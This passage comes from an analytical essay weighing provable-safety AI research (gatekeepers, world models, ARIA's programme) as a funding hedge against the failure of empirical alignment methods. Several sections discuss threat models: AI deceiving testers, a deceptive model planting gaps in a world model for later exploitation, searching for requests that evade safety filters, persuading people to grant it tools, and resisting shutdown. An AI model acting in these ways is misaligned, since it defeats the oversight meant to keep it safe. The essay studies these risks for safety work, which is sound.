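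The guarantee would still have some value if alignment failed. People could still write world models by hand, as engineers do for aircraft, and use an untrustworthy AI system to search for proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, which would give it little opportunity to cause harm. But it would know almost nothing about the world, so it couldn't draft a model of a power grid or a hospital. If frontier models became untrustworthy, researchers could therefore still use AI to find proofs but would lose much of its help with the world model, where they need it most.

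### Whether a specification repeats the problem of human feedback

RLHF goes wrong when people's ratings fail to capture what they want, and a specification can go wrong in the same way, as Dung and Mai warned. Even a specification for sorting a list is easy to get wrong. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Someone would notice this omission the first time they ran the program, but in a system that manages a hospital or a power grid, the missing requirement might concern a rare event.

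Dalrymple gives a more realistic example, a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. To prove that the limit holds, someone must first define an injury, choose how far into the future to look, and decide what doing nothing means. These choices affect what counts as harm. For example, if the grid would have failed without the controller, a blackout that the controller could easily have prevented does not count.

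Researchers could instead let a machine learn the difficult concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one option, a specification in formal logic in which a neural network supplies the meaning of a term such as "harm". The proof would then be only as good as that network's judgement in unfamiliar cases, which brings back the problem of generalisation. Another option is to infer people's values from their choices, but most kinds of data are compatible with several different accounts of those values, even when the data is unlimited.

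A specification has one advantage over a score from human raters. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing for them further. A model in RLHF training can usually raise its score further, and may do so by exploiting the raters' mistakes. A grid controller that has met its blackout limit has no such incentive, although a system trained to do well at its main task may still find ways around a poorly defined limit.

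The same paper replies to critics that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. It answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies are reasonable defences of provable safety on its own merits, but they don't help the case for funding it as insurance, because a difficulty that every approach faces is a shared cause of failure.

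Many useful specifications don't require a full account of human values. A machine that makes DNA could be designed not to produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and a chip could be designed not to run outside a permitted area. It can also be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a self-driving car to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit one. For tasks like these, provable safety largely avoids the difficulty RLHF has with specifying human values, but it doesn't for a general assistant that gives advice on any subject.

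AI may eventually help people write better specifications, but progress on proofs is a poor guide to progress on specifications, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong specification. Ammann's reading list includes a March 2026 paper by S. K. Lahiri on intent formalization, which means turning what a user wants into a formal specification. Its subtitle calls this "a grand challenge for reliable coding". Ordinary coding should be easier to specify than AI safety, since users can run a program and see whether it does what they meant.

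A shared reason for failure can greatly weaken the insurance argument. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the empirical agendas have a 40% chance of failing, and that half of those failures would happen because nobody can state precisely enough what people want. Provable safety would fail in those cases too. If it had a 5% chance of working in the other half, it would add 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the chance that something works, instead of the 0.02 it would add if it had a 5% chance whenever the empirical agendas failed.

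### Whether verification needs interpretability

Provable safety would be poor insurance against the failure of interpretability if it could succeed only when interpretability did. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a guarantee is possible even for an AI system nobody can interpret. They are clearly right about a gatekeeper that checks each action separately. If a controller proposes to cut a power station's output by a tenth, the gatekeeper has to determine how the cut would affect the grid, but not why the controller proposed it.

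Proving in advance that a network will always act safely is harder, because the proof must cover its calculations for every possible input. Some methods calculate, layer by layer, a range that each number in the network must fall within. These methods work without anyone knowing what the numbers mean, but they have not scaled to the largest models. Dalrymple's design avoids part of the difficulty by training the controller to be easy to verify. The resulting network might be smaller or less capable than the frontier model it came from.

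A mathematical guarantee depends on interpretability when the safety requirement refers to what a system believes. For example, a developer who can't define harmful advice might instead require a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, which is a central problem of interpretability. An alternative is to extract a readable decision procedure from a network and verify the procedure. This also depends on interpretability, and it looks less promising now that leading teams have turned to more practical work.

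So the correlation between the two agendas depends on the application. For a power grid or a DNA synthesiser, provable safety could succeed even if interpretability made no further progress. For general assistants, the most obvious ways around the specification problem would make provable safety rely on interpretability.

### An adversary that looks for the gaps

A more radical objection is that correlations don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make protections fail together even if they normally would not. A reader raised this in reply to a report on Dung and Mai's paper in Foom, an online magazine, and the magazine's writer accepted it as a valid criticism.

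Suppose two filters protect an AI model from harmful requests, and each misses 10,000 out of a million possible requests. If their errors are independent, both miss about 100 of the same requests. An attacker needs to find only one of those, which would take about 10,000 random guesses on average. A capable AI system that wanted to get past the filters could search much more cleverly. Safety against such a system depends on whether any request gets past both filters, and how hard it is to find.

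This objection applies more strongly to combinations of empirical methods than to a proof. If a theorem covers every request, an attacker cannot find an exception by searching. An attacker who can choose the demand can pick one on which the main system fails, which in effect raises f to 1 in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, f × q. The attacker can exploit a flaw in the backup but cannot create one by choosing a different demand, so q stays the same and the bound becomes q. In the nuclear example, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which is a serious loss of protection but far better than certain failure.

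The attacker can, however, look for situations in which the proof's assumptions are false. Past attacks on verified systems through their chips worked this way. An attacker could also replace the verified program with another one. Ammann notes that people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system they are using. An intelligent adversary makes errors in the world model more dangerous than the earlier formula for the grid suggests, because that formula only put a limit on the chance of an error at each step, and an adversary can steer towards the situations where the errors are.

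Some evidence suggests that verified systems can withstand determined attackers. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, those components held up under sustained red-teaming. But the attackers were people, and the components had limited jobs with clear specifications. An AI that understood the world better than the people who modelled it would have more ways to get around their assumptions.

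Developers can reduce the risk that an inaccurate world model undermines the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that also forbids the system from leaving the conditions in which its world model is known to be accurate, and a limit on how long the system may run before someone verifies it again. Both measures restrict what the system can do, and both work only if the people who write the model know where it stops being accurate.

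The defence is weakest if the adversary helped to write the assumptions. Littlewood and Rushby can treat q as fixed because the engineers finished the backup before the demand arrived, and nobody was trying to sabotage it. If a deceptive frontier model drafts the world model, it can deliberately leave out something for the controller to exploit later, and q could be close to 1 in exactly the cases where the empirical agendas have failed. A funder who wants insurance against deceptive AI should favour projects in which people write the assumptions themselves or can check every line, even though such projects will cover far fewer uses of AI.

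## Time, cost and adoption as causes of joint failure

Projects in which people write the assumptions themselves or check every line are slow and expensive. Even an agenda with a sound method fails if the method arrives too late or developers don't use it. Provable safety and the empirical agendas could therefore fail together without sharing a technical weakness.

### A cost that cheap methods avoid

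In Dung and Mai's comparison, unwillingness to accept the safety tax causes iterated amplification and Scientist AI to fail, and may cause debate to fail. RLHF avoids this problem because it makes chatbots more useful and less likely to insult customers, so companies would pay for it even if they weren't concerned about catastrophes. Iterated amplification would need a person to divide up every training task. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to use the ordinary ones.

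*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method with a low safety tax, which the paper measures by how hard a method is to implement and how much it reduces capability. The method adds synthetic data to the text from which a model first learns. It requires no new algorithm or architecture, and its effect on general capabilities appears to be marginal. Provable safety does badly on both measures, since every application needs its own world model and specification, and a controller that is easy to verify may be less capable.

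The safety tax is not strictly a common cause, since developers could reject provable safety as too expensive and go on using RLHF. But it can still greatly reduce the insurance's value. Suppose the empirical agendas have a 60% chance of success, and provable safety has a 5% chance if developers are willing to pay for it and none if they aren't. If there is a 50% chance that they are unwilling, regardless of whether the empirical agendas succeed, the value of provable safety falls from 0.02 (0.4 × 0.05) to 0.01. The correlation φ is zero in both cases, so a funder who looked only at correlation would miss the loss.

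### How competition affects both approaches

Competition is a better candidate for a common cause, because it puts pressure on every kind of safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several economic models of AI races. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain.

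*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people are more likely to choose unsafe development when they are behind. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent, and their choices also depended on what the opponent had done before. The game was highly simplified, and real companies also have to consider courts, customers and regulators. But if the result carries over, a developer who adopts a slow method would fall behind and become more inclined to give up on safety.

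A developer in a hurry might also cut evaluations short or release a model before researchers have worked out how to monitor it. That would hurt the empirical agendas, but it would probably hurt provable safety more, since a company that won't wait a month for red-teaming is unlikely to wait years for a world model.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. A company that runs an electricity grid has to answer for blackouts and may gain little from being first to use a new controller, so it has more reason to pay for a guarantee than a company selling chatbots. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects could pursue the more expensive safety techniques because they aren't under the same pressure as private laboratories. That would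 help pay for research, but somebody would still have to persuade or require companies to use the results.

Adoption also depends on how the empirical agendas fail. If a misaligned system caused a serious accident and the cause was clear to everyone, governments and customers might quickly become willing to pay for guarantees. If AI systems were deceiving their testers, developers would see good test results and have little reason to pay for guarantees. This is a problem for the insurance argument, because proofs have their greatest technical advantage over testing when deception is hidden.

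### Fifteen years and 5% of the value

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme addressed the adoption problem. It proposed that the world's leading AI developers and governments might agree to use very powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. Dalrymple hoped to create a scientific consensus that reaching that point would take less than 15 years, and that the systems would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

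These figures come with a simple game. Two players each choose between the safe route and mainstream development. On the safe route, they earn only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn for the first T years, and the full amount after that. Earnings further in the future count for less, at a discount rate of 5.33% a year, which was a US interest rate at the time. The share of unconstrained AI's total value that the safe route keeps is then

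α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

The term γᵀ is the share of the total value that comes after the first T years. Dalrymple plotted three combinations of T and α₀, for which the formula gives these results:

| | Years on the safe route (T) | Share of value earned meanwhile (α₀) | Share of total value kept (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
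| What would be true after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

Lacking better information, Dalrymple assumed that mainstream development has a 50% chance of ending in an accident that destroys all the value. If both players race, each has an even chance of winning and an even chance of avoiding an accident, so each can expect at least a quarter of the full value. The safe route, at 23%, is worse, so neither player would want an agreement.

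A player who races while the other holds back is almost certain to win, and can expect about half of the full value after allowing for accidents. An agreement is therefore stable only if the safe route is worth more than about half of the full value. A safe route worth 54% just meets this condition, provided it carries little risk of an accident. With exactly 15 years and 5%, α is about 49%, so Dalrymple's targets are close to the point where cooperation becomes rational. Even if cooperation is rational, two players who distrust each other could still race.

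The formula also shows how damaging delay is. On a 30-year route, doubling the earnings along the way from 3% to 6% raises α only from 23% to 26%, while shortening the route to 13 years without raising the earnings takes it to 52%. The result also depends on the players being patient. If they discounted the future at 20% a year, as a company that fears losing its market might, even the 10-year route would keep only about 30% of the value. Faster AI progress could make players less patient as well as leaving researchers less time.

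### What ARIA changed, and why

The programme began in mid-2024 with separate areas for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA (2025) then offered a single £18 million grant for one organisation to do all the machine-learning work, with a deadline of 1 October. It cancelled the competition that November because, as Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA, models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary skills "by default".

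According to Dalrymple, AI progress had made one part of the work unnecessary, and ARIA could spend the money on better tools. The change therefore doesn't show that rapid progress defeated provable safety. Dalrymple also hoped that frontier companies would train their models on those tools, since a model that has to prove its code correct in every case has less opportunity to cheat than one that only has to pass tests. However, the change makes the programme more dependent on companies it doesn't control.

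A later decision by ARIA is better evidence of a shared cause. In 2026 it dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and supply chains. The projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than giving people general access to a chatbot. ARIA explained that the plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that rapid progress had ruled this out. The first-round projects could finish, but the safer approach had lost much of its purpose before anyone had demonstrated it.

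In May 2026, Ammann revised Dalrymple's thesis and played down the prospect of a timely agreement on gatekeepers. At the same time, ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity projects that would produce results much sooner. Teams have six weeks to build and verify a piece of security software, an independent red team has a week to attack it, and everyone then spends a week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA has since funded eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In December 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals, although the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

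The move from a route of up to 15 years to eight-week cycles is consistent with rapid progress being especially hard on slow methods. Dalrymple gave this as a reason in the ARIA interview, saying that if AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and that information technology gives faster feedback. But a funder whose programme ends in 2027 would have some reason to prefer quick results anyway.

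Within two years, ARIA, one of provable safety's main supporters, gave up on the slowest part of the plan, which also needed the most agreement. That part would be unlikely to be ready as a replacement if the empirical agendas failed because AI had advanced too quickly. ARIA changed course before anyone had tried the full design, so the history doesn't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. It doesn't show a joint failure either, because rapid AI progress has also strained the empirical agendas but has not yet defeated them.

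### Faster AI and cheaper proofs

AI progress may also weaken empirical methods while making formal verification easier. UK AISI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, but they are also better at finding proofs, and the labor needed to write proofs has been one of the main obstacles to formal verification. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and ran to about 100,000 lines.

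AI systems can now find proofs that recently seemed far out of reach. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to the same report, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

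A month later, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. So AI provers can do more than fill in routine steps, and people can rely on a checked result before they understand it.

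To see how much this could matter to a funder, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and the empirical agendas have a 75% chance of success if it is slow and 45% if it is fast. Their overall chance is then 60%. Assume also that provable safety has an overall chance of 5% in every row of the table, and that its success is independent of theirs once the speed of progress is given.

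| How progress affects provable safety | Chance if progress is slow | Chance if progress is fast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5% | 5% | 0.020 |
| Fast progress leaves too little time | 9% | 1% | 0.014 |
| Fast progress makes proofs cheap enough to help | 3% | 7% | 0.023 |

In the last row, provable safety is worth more than an independent bet because it does best when the empirical agendas do worst. The figures are invented, and we don't yet have the evidence to tell which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. Much depends on whether proofs are the bottleneck.

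In mathematics, the statement to be proved is often already precise. Mathematicians had agreed on a precise statement of the Unique Games Conjecture, so the AI system only had to prove it. Nobody can give it an equally precise statement of what a safe hospital or power grid is. The Navier–Stokes result illustrates the problem more clearly because the equations model something physical. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so where the solution blows up, the equations no longer describe the fluid. The proof is still valid and a checker will still accept it, so somebody has to know from outside the mathematics where the model stops being true.

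Researchers can lack suitable models even for computers. ARIA notes that engineers usually define how a processor's instructions behave in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and may discover an ambiguity only when two processors behave differently. If researchers can't easily get an exact model of a chip that people designed, they will have much more trouble modelling a hospital.

This limits how much time faster proofs can save. If proofs took four-fifths of a project's time and AI made them instant, the project would still take a fifth of the original time. A model and specification that would take ten years to produce would still take ten years. AI could help to write those too, but then the guarantee would depend on people catching its mistakes. The third row of the table is therefore most plausible for software and well-understood machines, where good models exist or engineers can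 soon write them. For a general assistant, the second row seems more plausible.

AI progress could also make people more willing to pay for proofs. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. As attacks get cheaper, relying on unverified software costs more, and the safety tax on verified software looks smaller by comparison. This gives companies a commercial reason to adopt some of the tools that provable safety needs, but much less reason to put a frontier model behind a gatekeeper. Software that securely contains AI agents would still be useful if the empirical agendas failed.

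### People and hardware that every method relies on

No matter how cheap proofs become, people will still have to install the verified system, and it will still run on physical machines. A correct proof cannot stop an operator from turning off the gatekeeper. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, call such dependencies on people and hardware bottlenecks. Every safety mechanism relies on fallible people to write the rules and the code, and on devices that can break, such as a switch that cuts the power. They argue that this realistically limits how reliable any safety measure can be.

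Their second difficulty is that safety gets disproportionately harder as it approaches perfection. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. Proofs partly avoid this problem because they cover every case at once, but it still applies to making the world model more accurate and training operators not to make mistakes.

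Cybersecurity illustrates how much the bottlenecks matter. ARIA cites estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone. The rest involves methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with a supplier's products. Even flawless software would therefore not prevent most of today's losses, and attackers who could no longer break the code would put more effort into the other methods. ARIA responds that defenders would then have fewer weaknesses left to protect and could concentrate their resources on those.

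A similar answer works for the insurance argument. Suppose there is a 5% chance that human error or faulty hardware would defeat every approach to alignment, and that this accounts for part of the empirical agendas' 40% chance of failure. Provable safety could then help only in the other 35%. With a 5% chance of success there, it would be worth 0.0175 instead of 0.02. Bottlenecks can therefore rule out near-perfect safety while reducing the value of this bet by only an eighth. They would reduce it more if they caused most of the empirical agendas' failures, for example because governments were too disorganised to enforce any safety rule. In that case a funder would do better to fund institutions.

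Cappelen and colleagues use the bottlenecks to support a more radical conclusion, that safety measures may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk only helps the climber get higher before falling. Similarly, a safety measure might delay the first serious AI failure until AI is powerful enough to do much more harm. The objection applies to provable safety because one of its aims is to let AI run critical infrastructure, and a convincing but flawed guarantee could lead people to give AI more control there than they otherwise would.

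The argument works only if withholding the safety measure would keep AI less powerful. That may be true for a grid operator who would refuse to use an unverified controller, but it is much less likely for developers in a race, who would keep making AI more powerful without the measure.

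## How much funding low correlation justifies

Even if provable safety shared no cause of failure with the empirical agendas, a funder would not know from that alone whether to pay for it. A method can be independent of the others and still be hopeless, or be a worse use of the money than something else.

### Hopeless ideas are uncorrelated too

The value of a bet is the probability that the empirical agendas fail multiplied by the probability that the bet succeeds if they do. A proposal to align AI by astrology would fail for reasons unrelated to RLHF, but it would still be worthless because it has no chance of succeeding. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 4. Premise 3 only gives a reason to think that provable safety's chances don't fall sharply when the other methods fail.

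The objection is correct, and only an estimate can answer it. Unfortunately, few people can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance by thinking about it, and the value of the bet differs tenfold between the two. It is somewhat easier to consider each way the empirical agendas might fail. In this invented example, they have a 40% chance of failing, and each failure has one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Chance of this failure | Provable safety's chance if it happens | Value |
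|---|---|---|---|
| Models deceive their testers | 12% | 8% | 0.0096 |
| Training generalises dangerously | 10% | 8% | 0.0080 |
| AI advances too fast for researchers | 10% | 1% | 0.0010 |
| Nobody can state precisely what people want | 4% | 1% | 0.0004 |
| Developers refuse to pay for safety | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 40% | 4.8% | 0.0190 |

If ten percentage points shifted from deception and bad generalisation to AI advancing too fast, the total would fall to 0.012, even though provable safety would be just as effective against each problem. Two funders who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about the grant because they weight the problems differently.

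A figure of 8% is defensible for machines that engineers know how to model, because engineers have already verified compilers and AI can now find proofs. Nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose AI system, so even a figure of 1% is a guess for those systems.

### A precedent from vaccines

In 2020, governments had to decide whether to pay for vaccine factories before anyone knew which COVID-19 vaccines would work. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, calculated which candidates each country should back. They grouped the candidates by platform, meaning the underlying technology, and by subcategory within each platform. A candidate succeeded only if nothing went wrong at any of four levels:

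| Level | Chance of no problem, as of August 2020 |
|---|---|
| Any vaccine against the virus | 0.9 |
| Platform | 0.8 if long established, 0.6 for RNA, 0.4 for DNA |
| Subcategory | 0.8 |
| Individual candidate | 0.5 in phase 3 trials, down to 0.14 before human trials |

An RNA vaccine in phase 3, the last stage of trials before approval, therefore had a 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 21.6% chance. A second one from the same subcategory would have the same chance, but a problem at any of the top three levels would defeat both. With these probabilities, one can calculate how much different backups would add to the first RNA vaccine:

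| Backup | Chance of success | Chance that it succeeds and the first vaccine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Second phase 3 RNA vaccine, same subcategory | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| Phase 3 DNA vaccine | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| DNA vaccine not yet in human trials | 4.0% | 3.1% |

The phase 3 DNA vaccine is a third less likely to work than the second RNA vaccine but slightly more valuable as a backup. Supporters of provable safety have this trade in mind. The DNA vaccine that hasn't reached human trials is just as different from the RNA vaccines, but it adds much less because it is so unlikely to work.

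Ahuja and colleagues recommended very broad portfolios of vaccine candidates for rich countries. If the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year cost $10, the United States should have backed 27 candidates and Chile 12, with more money going to the likeliest ones. Low-income countries should have backed only one or two on average. At $40, the United States should have backed only 12. Long shots were therefore worth buying only for buyers who had a great deal at stake and faced a low enough price. Spending also had diminishing returns, since half the ideal budget would have produced about 80% of the worldwide benefit, or $109 per person instead of $137.

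Ahuja and colleagues also tested a higher correlation within subcategories and found that countries should then back more candidates. They doubled the chance of a problem in the subcategory and halved the chance of a problem with the individual candidate, intending to keep the overall odds constant. But for a vaccine in phase 1 trials, these changes raise the combined chance of passing both levels from about 18% to 37%. Expected benefits also rose, which higher correlation alone should not cause. The better odds may therefore explain much of the increase in the number of candidates to back.

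Governments spent heavily, though less than Ahuja and colleagues advised. One co-author recalled in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that the suggestion that rich countries invest $100 billion or more met with "sticker shock". By early 2021 several vaccines had worked, including the RNA ones, so diversification had not turned out to be critical. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged that these successes might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated the chances of success or the correlation. Even so, they estimated that the capacity they recommended would have let the world finish vaccinating in October 2021 instead of June 2022, a gain worth $1.14 trillion.

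Alignment funders can use the same method of writing down shared causes level by level, but they can't reuse the numbers. Ahuja and colleagues had historical data on vaccine development, while no alignment agenda has yet succeeded or failed with very capable AI. The funding they proposed would have built factories for existing vaccines, and they point out that the costs and prospects of research are harder to judge. Clinical trials also showed which vaccines worked, whereas alignment researchers have no equally trustworthy trial for a system that may behave well only when it recognises a test.

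### High risk and low correlation are separate reasons

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, wrote that it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. It called this approach hits-based giving because it suspected that a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and *Hits-Based Giving* is the current version of its policy. *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The funder considers the two grants equally good, so it neither seeks nor avoids risk.

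Correlation doesn't affect that comparison. Two of the risky grants would prevent 1,000 deaths on average whether or not they tended to succeed together, because the lives saved would add up. Correlation does matter for alignment, because the benefits of alignment successes overlap.

A project can be risky without being independent of other methods, and independent without being risky. A new variant of RLHF could be a high-risk bet that succeeds only where ordinary RLHF does, while a verified switch that cuts the power to a data centre could be a fairly safe bet that depends very little on RLHF. A funder who accepts hits-based giving can therefore answer the objection that provable safety will probably fail, but still needs a reason to expect that it would succeed when the other methods don't.

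Coefficient Giving supports its policy with examples. In 2017 it began making large grants to David Baker's laboratory, which had struggled to attract steady funding for its plan to use machine learning in protein design. Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments, such as gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved any lives. A few famous successes can show that unlikely projects sometimes work, but they can't establish how often.

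The funder also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. Such a bias would matter more for provable safety than for most research. If an estimate is four percentage points too high, an agenda given a 60% chance of success is still a good bet at 56%, but one given a 5% chance falls to 1% and loses four-fifths of its value.

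Paying in stages would lower the expected cost. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success. The funder first spends $10 million on a team to write a world model and a specification for one real hospital or power grid, and on outside experts to look for mistakes. If three-quarters of such programmes would fail this test, and failing it means the whole approach is hopeless, the funder can stop after a failure without reducing the chance of success. The expected cost is then $10 million + 0.25 × $90 million = $32.5 million, about a third of the full price.

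### Other unusual bets compete for the same money

Other approaches might also succeed where the empirical agendas fail, and some would do a similar job to provable safety. Scientist AI, as Dung and Mai describe it, would have one component that forms theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions, with an explicit statement of uncertainty. It could speed up safety research and, like a gatekeeper, act as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would not need a proof, so it might succeed even if verification turned out to be too difficult.

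Dung and Mai find few failure modes for Scientist AI, but they are unsure it would stay safe at very high capability. It might develop goals that no one intended, or it might persuade people to give it tools even if it was built only to answer questions. Scientist AI also shares two of provable safety's main weaknesses, a high safety tax and the need for a good model of the world.

These shared weaknesses reduce the value of funding both provable safety and Scientist AI. Suppose the empirical agendas have a 40% chance of failing, and provable safety has a 5% chance of succeeding if they do. Funding provable safety would then add 2 percentage points to the chance that at least one agenda works. If Scientist AI would also have worked in half of the cases where provable safety succeeds, provable safety would add only 1 point to a portfolio that already included Scientist AI. A funder should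 therefore compare each unusual bet with the other unusual bets as well as with RLHF.

Some rivals are much narrower. Dung and Mai mention POST agents, AI systems proposed by Elliott Thornley that would not resist being shut down. Developers could keep the method for training them in reserve and switch to it if ordinary training began to produce systems that resisted shutdown. It would insure against only that failure, but would probably cost much less than a gatekeeper.

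Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents reason and choose, is even further from today's neural networks. Krakovna defended MIRI's work in this area because no other group was exploring the same assumptions. But agent foundations is further than provable safety from giving developers something to use, since provable safety already has working tools for ordinary software. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders now favour a global pause in AI development, followed by technology to enhance human intelligence so that more capable people can solve alignment. That is discouraging for agent foundations, though the leaders doubt all technical alignment work at humanity's present level of ability, including provable safety.

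Slowing AI development could make every other method more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of slow and fast progress, the empirical agendas had a 75% chance of succeeding if progress was slow and a 45% chance if it was fast. A campaign that raised the chance of slow progress from 50% to 55% would add 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 to their chance of success. Provable safety was worth 0.014 in the case where fast progress left it too little time. A modest political success could therefore be worth as much as the whole research programme, and would also give that programme more time.

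Dung and Mai also think that political efforts to shape the pace of AI could be enormously valuable, since sudden gains in capability may defeat most of the techniques they studied. In the dialogue between Vals and davidad, Dalrymple, who argued for international governance at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, now sees little hope for it. Dalrymple thinks that governments have lost interest and that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway because of openly available models and China's progress in chipmaking. A funder who agrees has reason to put less money into slowing AI, but also to lower the estimate for any version of provable safety that needs a long time.

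### One funder's grants and the whole field's

The money could instead go to the best empirical agenda. When a fourth empirical agenda still had a 10% chance of success in the hard case, it was worth more than twice as much as an independent bet with a 5% chance. But that comparison assumed that the two cost the same and both started from nothing. Funders already spend far more on empirical research, where the next grant may accomplish less.

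Safety funding has grown quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, another philanthropic funder, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure.

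These totals don't show how much each approach receives. Coefficient Giving's figure combines technical safety, security and efforts to bring people and organisations into the field. The clearest figure for provable safety is ARIA's £59 million programme, which averages about £17 million a year. That is roughly 2% of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026, and part of it goes to general software tools.

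A small share of funding does not prove neglect, since provable safety might deserve only 2%. The choice depends on how much the next grant would achieve. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year on empirical work and $50 million on provable safety. Suppose also that doubling the empirical budget would raise that work's chance of success from 60% to 65%, and doubling the provable safety budget would raise its chance from 5% to 6%. If the gains are spread evenly over the new money and the outcomes are independent, an extra $10 million for empirical research adds about 0.0005 to the chance that at least one approach succeeds, while the same amount for provable safety adds about 0.0008. But if doubling the provable safety budget raised its chance by only half a percentage point, the extra $10 million would add about 0.0004 there, and empirical research would be the better choice. Nobody knows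 the actual rates of return well enough to say which should get the next grant.

A charity or government might also get less from empirical work because its grant could simply replace money that a company would have spent. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that alignment research often makes AI more useful, so companies already have a reason to pay for it. They advise public-interest funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Gatekeepers for frontier AI fit that description better than RLHF does. Verified commercial software fits it less well, because its buyers benefit directly. Some empirical work, such as looking for hidden deception, may fit it just as well as gatekeepers do.

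The right mix for the field is also different from the right mix for one funder. Suppose $50 million of a $1 billion total should go to provable safety, and other funders supply only $20 million of that. A funder with the last $30 million should then give all of it to provable safety. If it copied the field's ideal mix instead, it would give provable safety 5%, or $1.5 million, and leave a gap of $28.5 million. ARIA can therefore fund only provable safety and still make the field more diverse.

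For the same reason, a funder has to know what others are funding. Two funders who notice the same $30 million gap might both fill it, giving provable safety too much money, or each might leave it to the other, giving it too little. More detailed public data on funding would help, especially now that Coefficient Giving's budget is large enough for its mistakes to affect much of the field.

### Preparing for the hardest cases

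Money for provable safety might also be wasted because it prepares for cases too difficult to be worth the effort. Carlsmith separates how hard alignment is, which nobody can change, from how competently people respond. The overall chance of success is the average of the chances at each level of difficulty, weighted by how likely each level is. Additional effort should go where it raises this overall chance the most. This is a different aim from being safe however hard the problem is, which Carlsmith calls possibly "not the best target for marginal resources".

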